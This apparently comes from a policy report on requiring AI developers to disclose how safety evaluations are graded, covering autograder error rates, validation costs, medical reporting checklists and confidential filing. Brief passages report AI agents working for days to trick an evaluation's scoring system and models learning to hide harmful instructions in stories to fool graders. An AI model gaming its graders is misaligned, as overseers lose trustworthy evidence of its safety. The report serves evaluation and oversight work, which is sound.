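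Developers can also add missing information after publication. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing it, and listed the changes at the front. These included fixes to wrong model names on several figures and to an error in the description of a result. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 also has a change log. Developers could use change logs to publish a late validation study, or to report that they had replaced a grader and rescored the responses.

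Developers may give other details only to the authorities. Reed and colleagues note that several developers share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as government institutes. Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's law and the EU Code of Practice, so the company prepares material for regulators as well as the public. It also publishes a redacted version of its broader risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among the recent changes to the company's safety policy.

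If a card gives no validation result, the developer may have sent one to a regulator, kept it internally or never validated the grader. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, but the public cannot tell which is true. A developer could clarify this in one sentence, for example by stating that experts had checked 300 of the grader's verdicts and that the AI Office had the results. This would give the regulator a specific claim to check without revealing anything about weapons or jailbreaks.

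## Arguments for and against mandatory disclosure

If the law required developers to disclose how they grade, a developer without a validation result would have to admit it. The case for such a mandate has five premises:

1. Regulators rely on evaluation scores.
2. Nobody can interpret a score properly without knowing how often its grader makes mistakes.
3. Developers do not reliably disclose these mistakes unless someone makes them.
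4. Disclosure costs little compared with what is at stake.
5. Regulators can use the information.

McCaslin and colleagues present much of the case for mandatory disclosure, though they propose a reporting standard rather than a law. They argue that governments need detailed evidence from evaluations to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Scores and the rest of the evidence

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a comparison of benchmark scores can relieve a developer of some of its duties, which suggests that regulators base decisions on automated evaluations. The international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), notes the growing role of these evaluations, but that is weaker evidence because it doesn't by itself show that regulators use them to make decisions.

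A critic of mandatory disclosure could argue that one faulty grader matters little because release decisions rest on all the evidence, including red teaming, safeguards and monitoring after release. Developers describe their decisions this way. Anthropic, for example, drew on several tests when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 might have crossed a weapons threshold. But no developer appears to have publicly used this argument to justify keeping grading errors private.

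Running several tests helps if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a developer runs five tests, and grading errors have a 20% chance of putting each result on the wrong side of its threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance that three or more results are wrong is only about 6%. But if one lenient grader marked all five tests, its leniency could make all five results wrong together up to 20% of the time. A regulator can't tell which situation it faces unless the developer discloses what graded each test.

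### What a score means without its error rates

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models grade the same responses with the same rubric. The responses came from two open models, which each answered 900 prompts presenting 100 harmful requests in nine disguises, such as a story or a question about the past. For one model, the share of responses graded as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader. In the other model's 900 responses, Llama 3.1 8B found no cases of compliance, while Claude Opus 5 found 179.

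Llama's verdicts still matched those of the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the second model's responses, because most of those responses were clear refusals. Llama and two other small graders tended to mark harmful answers as merely evasive when the answers were written as a story or a history lesson. People who labelled samples of the responses put the compliance rates at about 27% and 28%, which suggests that the low estimates were badly wrong.

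Leading developers would probably not grade with models this small. Without the three weakest graders, the highest estimate was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest across four sets of responses. An error of that size could still put a result on the wrong side of a threshold.

A critic of a mandate could argue that regulators should receive the raw transcripts instead, because they could then regrade the responses themselves and might learn more than from any description of the grader. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that releasing transcripts is "a prerequisite for meaningful safety and compliance evaluation" of AI agents, though they did not propose transcripts as a substitute for information about graders.

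One problem is the amount of reading. At eight minutes per response, an expert would need about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to grade 2,000 responses. The regulator would probably use an autograder for most of them and would then have to validate it.

Transcripts don't show how the developer turned responses into a score. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of what GPT-6 Astra can do. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model was able to help but unwilling. This is a cautious choice, because it may overstate the model's ability but is unlikely to understate it. Someone who read only the transcript might count the refusal as a failure. A regulator that can get both transcripts and grading details should therefore do so.

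Another possible objection is that error rates can make weak evidence look precise. Nobody appears to have opposed disclosure on these grounds, but researchers have warned about the risk in their own results. Gupta and Tanwisuth, for example, report 68.6% agreement, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 77%, and caution that this figure doesn't show how much different people would agree with each other.

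The choice of statistic can also mislead. On the consistency-of-tone scale that Keeman and Keeman used, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 but the intraclass correlation was only 0.28. They warn against trusting a measure just because its agreement number looks good.

A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the underlying counts, the number of labellers and a confidence interval. Leaving out the error rate doesn't make the score less misleading, because readers then tend to treat the grader as error-free.

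### Whether developers will disclose voluntarily

Leading developers' model cards often describe expert graders well but rarely give an autograder's error rates. A critic of mandatory disclosure could reply that voluntary practice is improving and the law should give it time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports some progress in how developers treat outside evaluators. Some recent evaluators got more time or could read the model's reasoning. But access remained inconsistent. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

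Martino Lena describes a sharper change, in which Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK institute access, but a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Both examples concern access to models, not grading. They show that voluntary practice can improve on the whole and still change from one release to the next. Neither Charnock and colleagues nor Martino Lena uses the improvement as an argument against rules.

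Developers also have a reason not to disclose before others do. Suppose two developers each report that 4% of their model's responses are unsafe, and both use graders that miss a quarter of unsafe responses. If only one discloses its grader's miss rate, readers will correct its figure to about 5.3% and leave the other's at 4%. Its model will then look less safe, although the two are equally safe. A mandate would remove this disadvantage by making both disclose.

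In theory, competition could lead developers to disclose their grading methods without a law. A developer with a very accurate grader gains by publishing its error rates, so readers might start to assume that developers who publish nothing have something to hide. But this works only if readers know why a developer published nothing, and at present they can't tell whether its grader is poor or it gave its results only to a regulator.

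McCaslin and colleagues also cite companies in other industries that used selective or manipulated evidence to support safety claims, including Volkswagen in its emissions tests and Merck in its data on the painkiller Vioxx. These cases show what can happen when a company controls the evidence about its own product, but they do not show that AI developers have done the same with grading.

### What disclosure costs

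Developers can disclose facts they already have with very little effort. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet. Bin Safi proposes eight items that should accompany any jailbreak score, including the exact grading model, the full rubric and the number of responses that received each label. None of the eight takes extra work to report. The label counts alone would have raised suspicion about Llama's grading, because it marked 180 responses as evasive and none as compliant.

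Measuring error rates costs more because people have to label responses. This is the best-supported form of the cost objection, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that expert grading is slow and expensive.

A small validation study can still be useful. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of when AI agents lie, used 60 items that two people had labelled without seeing the autograders' verdicts. The researchers developed their grading prompt on half of the items and kept the other half for a final test. They accepted an autograder only if, on both halves, its kappa was at least 0.70 and the human labellers disagreed with no more than 15% of its verdicts of lying. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

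Sixty items are enough to reject a bad grader but too few to show that a good one rarely misses anything. The study calls its 15% limit a "false-positive rate", but the limit applies to the share of accusations that were false. A mandate would therefore need to define its terms, even for careful researchers.

A more precise study costs more, and the cost depends mainly on how rare unsafe responses are. Suppose two experts each label 200 safe and 100 unsafe responses, at eight minutes per response and $150 an hour. The work takes 80 hours and costs $12,000. But if only 2% of responses are unsafe, the experts would have to read about 5,000 random responses to find 100 unsafe ones. That would take more than 1,300 hours and cost about $200,000. A stratified sample would reduce the cost.

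Even $200,000 is a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, but it could be prohibitive for one with ten employees. No small developer appears to have made this objection publicly about grading, perhaps because current rules affect so few of them. California's law and the EU Code are already less demanding for smaller companies. A mandate with similar exceptions would address most of the objection, but the exceptions would also apply to a small company that built a very dangerous model.

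Whether the cost is worthwhile also depends on how often disclosure would change a decision. Spending $200,000 is justified if it reduces the chance of a billion-dollar accident by at least one in 5,000. Nobody appears to have estimated how much disclosure would actually reduce that chance. Supporters of a mandate can reasonably argue that a reduction of this size is plausible for a test used to decide whether to release a model, though it is much less plausible for a minor test.

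### Whether regulators can use the information

Regulators may lack the staff to check error rates, because they compete with AI companies for the same specialists. No authority, developer or researcher appears to have made this argument publicly. The Future Society and two other groups came closest, in an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their results.

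Using error rates takes far less work than checking them. An official who has the counts of true and false positives and negatives can calculate both rates and correct a score in a few minutes. Better software could help officials check the rates. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a tool that displays evidence relevant to the EU Code, and its developers ran a user study to see whether people who don't build AI could understand it.

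The tool's two LLM judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, so its agreement figure covers fewer responses than the other judge's. A regulator would need to know whether those 12 were among the most hazardous.

To check a developer's error rates, a regulator would need its own experts to label some of the same responses. Labelling 100 responses at eight minutes each would take about 13 hours. If the developer had mislabelled 5% of its validation sample, 100 responses chosen at random from it would almost certainly include at least one error. The regulator would find it harder to decide whether a disagreement was an error or an honest difference of opinion.

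A regulator with few staff could check a handful of developers each year, chosen partly at random. Developers would then have a reason to report accurately even when nobody was checking them, particularly where the law allows fines for misleading information. A mandate would be much less valuable if the regulator never checked, as experience in medical research suggests.

### Whether the science is ready for rules

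A mandate could be premature even if all five premises are true. NIST describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" and has kept its guidance voluntary. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) praises NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods in a rapidly evolving field. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's August draft helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

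These are good reasons not to fix the grading method in law, but weaker reasons not to require developers to describe the method they used. None of these organisations specifically opposes such a requirement. Hugging Face also wants developers to report results in widely used formats that people and software can read, which would make disclosure easier.

The most detailed objection to fixed requirements comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contrasts general-purpose AI with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. It is fairly easy to specify how to test the classifier, because it has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and its risks are well understood. A general-purpose model can receive almost any request and produce almost any response, so the Forum wants separate guidance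 for such models.

The contrast holds for the model under test, but much less for its grader. Within a single evaluation, a grader reads responses to a known set of questions and returns one of a few verdicts. Even if the grader is a general-purpose model in other settings, in this role it is more like the pneumonia classifier, and people have been measuring the errors of such classifiers for decades.

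The objection is still partly valid where nobody can establish the right verdict, for example on whether an AI agent's research plan is "novel". For such tests, a rule should let developers report how much qualified graders disagreed instead of requiring an error rate.

### What happened when medicine adopted reporting rules

Diagnostic tests raise much the same problem as graders, because both can be wrong. In 2003, researchers published STARD, a checklist of what to report in a study of a diagnostic test's accuracy. Medical journals, rather than governments, apply the checklist, whose 2015 version has 30 items.

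When researchers began studying AI systems that diagnose disease, STARD, a checklist for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, had no version for AI. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, a plan for such a version, argues that this made it hard for readers to judge the quality of these studies or compare their results. Sounderajah et al. (2025) published the finished version in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. More than 240 people helped develop it, and it adds or modifies 18 items.

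Many of the items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* apply directly to grading. In STARD's terms, the "index test" is the test under study, which here would be the autograder:

| STARD-AI item | Equivalent in a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Who annotated the data, and their experience | Who supplied the human labels, and their qualifications |
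| The index test, in enough detail to repeat it | The autograder's model, prompt and settings |
| Cut-offs for a positive result, and whether the researchers set them in advance | The score at which a response counts as positive, and when the evaluator chose it |
| Whether the people applying the reference standard knew the index test's results | Whether labellers saw the autograder's verdicts |
| How the researchers handled indeterminate results | What happened when the grader refused or gave an unreadable verdict |
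| A table comparing the index test with the reference standard | The counts of true and false positives and negatives |
| Estimates of accuracy, with their precision | Error rates with confidence intervals |

The checklist has no separate item for agreement between annotators, so a rule for AI evaluations would have to add one.

STARD's effect on reporting has been modest. In 12 medical journals, the average article reported 11.9 of the original 25 items in 2000, before STARD existed, and 13.6 in 2004. More recent reviews of 1,115 studies found that authors reported about 53% of the 2015 checklist on average, with no clear improvement over time.

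Requiring a reporting checklist seems to help a little more than recommending it. The journal Radiology recommended the STARD checklist for years before making it compulsory in 2016. The median article reported 18 of 29 items in 2015 and 19.5 in 2019. Reporting of some items improved greatly. For example, the share of articles with a diagram of how patients moved through the study rose from 38% to 96%. The comparison had no control group, so the new rule may not have caused all of the improvement.

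Only three of the 27 Radiology articles from 2019 included the table comparing the new test with the reference standard, even though the checklist that called for it was compulsory. Readers can calculate every error rate from this table, so its frequent omission is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about graders' errors.

A randomised trial illustrates how compulsory checklists can fail. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,689 papers on animal research submitted to PLOS ONE. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist stating where the paper covered each reporting guideline. No accepted paper in either group met the guidelines in full. Only one of 38 items improved, with the share of papers describing how the animals were kept rising from 52% to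 74%.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the papers. Hair and colleagues note that reporting did improve significantly at ten Nature journals after the journals required authors to complete a different checklist when revising their papers. The two cases differ in more than one way, so they don't prove that enforcement made the difference, but they suggest that a regulator should not expect much from a disclosure form that nobody checks.

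A regulator has some advantages over a journal. It can demand missing information and, in the EU, fine a company that gives misleading answers. It could also focus on a short list and return as incomplete any submission that lacks the four counts, a check that takes no statistical expertise. But a regulator may hesitate to delay a major product over a missing table, whereas a journal can easily refuse a paper.

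### Who should see the details

Publishing all grading materials would let the most people check the grading, but a rubric for testing whether a model can help build weapons may itself be hazardous. A developer may also regard its grading prompts as a trade secret, especially if it uses them to train models too.

There are four main ways to disclose grading details:

| Approach | Who can check the grading | Main weakness |
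|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Can reveal hazards and trade secrets, and makes the grader easier to game |
| Confidential filing | The regulator | The public doesn't know whether the regulator checked anything |
| Attestation | An independent party | Its value depends on what the party examined and how independent it is |
| Published statistics, with prompts withheld | Anyone can correct the score, but only insiders can assess the rubric | Accurate error rates can conceal a bad definition of "unsafe" |

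Confidential filing protects most secrets, but leaks remain possible. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders who work with several AI companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. They think companies can manage such risks with measures that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. These measures would apply even to deep access to a model's internal workings, so they should be more than enough to protect a grading prompt. They also take up staff time, which Charnock and colleagues consider the other main drawback of giving outsiders more access.

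An attestation gives the public something to rely on when the details must stay secret. METR, an independent evaluator, provided one after three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying a hacking incident. In the statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". The statement names the investigators and describes the limits of their work, so readers know roughly how much weight to give it.

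An institute could make its attestation about grading more specific, for example by stating that it had read the full rubric, recalculated the error rates from 300 labelled responses and found no mistakes. Readers would learn almost nothing about the grader from a statement that the institute had "reviewed the evaluation".

Developers can avoid most of the hazards by publishing the statistics and withholding the prompts. The statistics might still help attackers if the same classifier grades tests and blocks requests in the live product, because a high miss rate in one category would reveal where the product's defences are weak. In that case, the developer could give those figures only to the regulator.

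The main limitation of statistics is that they cannot show whether the rubric is sensible. If the rubric passes any response with a safety warning, the grader could have error rates close to zero while the model gives dangerous instructions beneath the warnings. Someone outside the company therefore has to read the rubric, even if the public doesn't. For a weapons test, published statistics and a confidentially filed rubric would together show more than either alone.

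### Training models to please the grader

A developer that knows how a grader works can train its model to get good verdicts without making the model safer. In Bin Safi's results, several small graders marked harmful instructions as evasive when the instructions appeared in a story, so a model trained to get good verdicts from those graders might learn to put harmful instructions in stories instead of refusing to give them.

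Keeping the grading prompt secret gives little protection when a developer grades its own model, because the developer already has the prompt. Publishing it may even help in that case, since outsiders could notice an obvious weakness in the grader. Secrecy matters more when a regulator or an outside tester does the grading, because the developer might never see the prompt unless it is published.

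Published prompts can also end up in the training data for later models, so a model could learn the grading criteria without anyone intending it. The AAIMES Network raises the same concern about test questions and recommends that evaluators keep some of them private. Models may also look for the criteria themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that AI agents had worked for days to trick an evaluation's scoring system.

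An evaluator can check whether a model has learned to exploit its grader by keeping a second grader or a set of human labels out of training. Suppose a developer trains a model against one grader, and the share of responses which that grader marks unsafe falls from 8% to 2%. If people who label a sample of the new responses still find 7% unsafe, the model has mostly learned to produce unsafe responses that the grader misses. Error rates measured before training would not reveal this, because the grader now misses a larger share of unsafe responses. A disclosure rule should therefore require the grader's error rates on responses from the model being released, not an earlier version.

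### Forms a mandate could take

The simplest mandate would require every developer to report the same fixed items, such as the eight that Bin Safi proposes. Regulators could then easily see what was missing and compare developers. But a fixed list may not suit every test. A requirement to name the grading model makes no sense when human experts did the grading, and a list written for today's autograders could soon be out of date.

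A "disclose or explain" rule is more flexible because it lets developers omit an item if they give a reason. McCaslin and colleagues use this approach for validation. Martino Lena recommends something similar, in which the AI Office would specify which choices developers have to justify but not what they should choose. This kind of rule would suit decisions such as OpenAI's treatment of refusals, where a regulator needs to know what the developer chose but may have no reason to forbid it.

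Developers may copy the same empty explanation from one report to the next. To discourage this, a regulator could accept "we lacked the time to recruit experts" once and reject it for the next model. Explanations are still more useful than blanks. One study's completed STARD-AI checklist gives no page number for several items, including how the researchers chose their sample size and whether they had stored the system's outputs for auditing. A reader can't tell whether the researchers skipped these steps, considered them irrelevant or forgot to fill in the entries.

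A third approach would require more when a result matters more to the decision to release a model. Several proposals in related areas work on this principle:

- *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends stricter checks on medical LLM judges as the risk to patients rises. One check uses known errors of varying severity to see whether a judge confuses minor mistakes with life-threatening ones.
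- Charnock and colleagues suggest that limited access may be enough for outside evaluators of a minor update, but that they may need full access when a release depends on their results.
- NFHA and the groups that signed its letter want higher standards for AI in areas such as housing, lending and healthcare. Their tiers depend on where people use a system, not on how much a particular test result matters.

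This approach answers two of the objections to a mandate. If a decision rests on many kinds of evidence, developers would have only minor duties for a test that has little influence on it. They would also spend money on expert labels where better information is most likely to change the decision.

A rule that required less disclosure for less important tests would need safeguards, because the developer usually decides which tests matter. A developer that got an unfavorable result could call the test exploratory and report less about it. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to state whether they set their danger thresholds before or after running a test. A regulator could similarly require developers to declare each test's importance before running it.

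The regulator could not judge a result's importance only by its distance from the threshold, because a poor grader can make a dangerous result look safe. Suppose a model scores 20% on a capability test with a threshold of 60%. Because the score is so far below the threshold, the developer might have to explain little. But if the grader recognises only 30% of the responses that show the dangerous ability and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 67%. A rule that requires more explanation for results closer to the threshold would therefore still need a minimum for every test, including enough human labels to detect a grader this bad.
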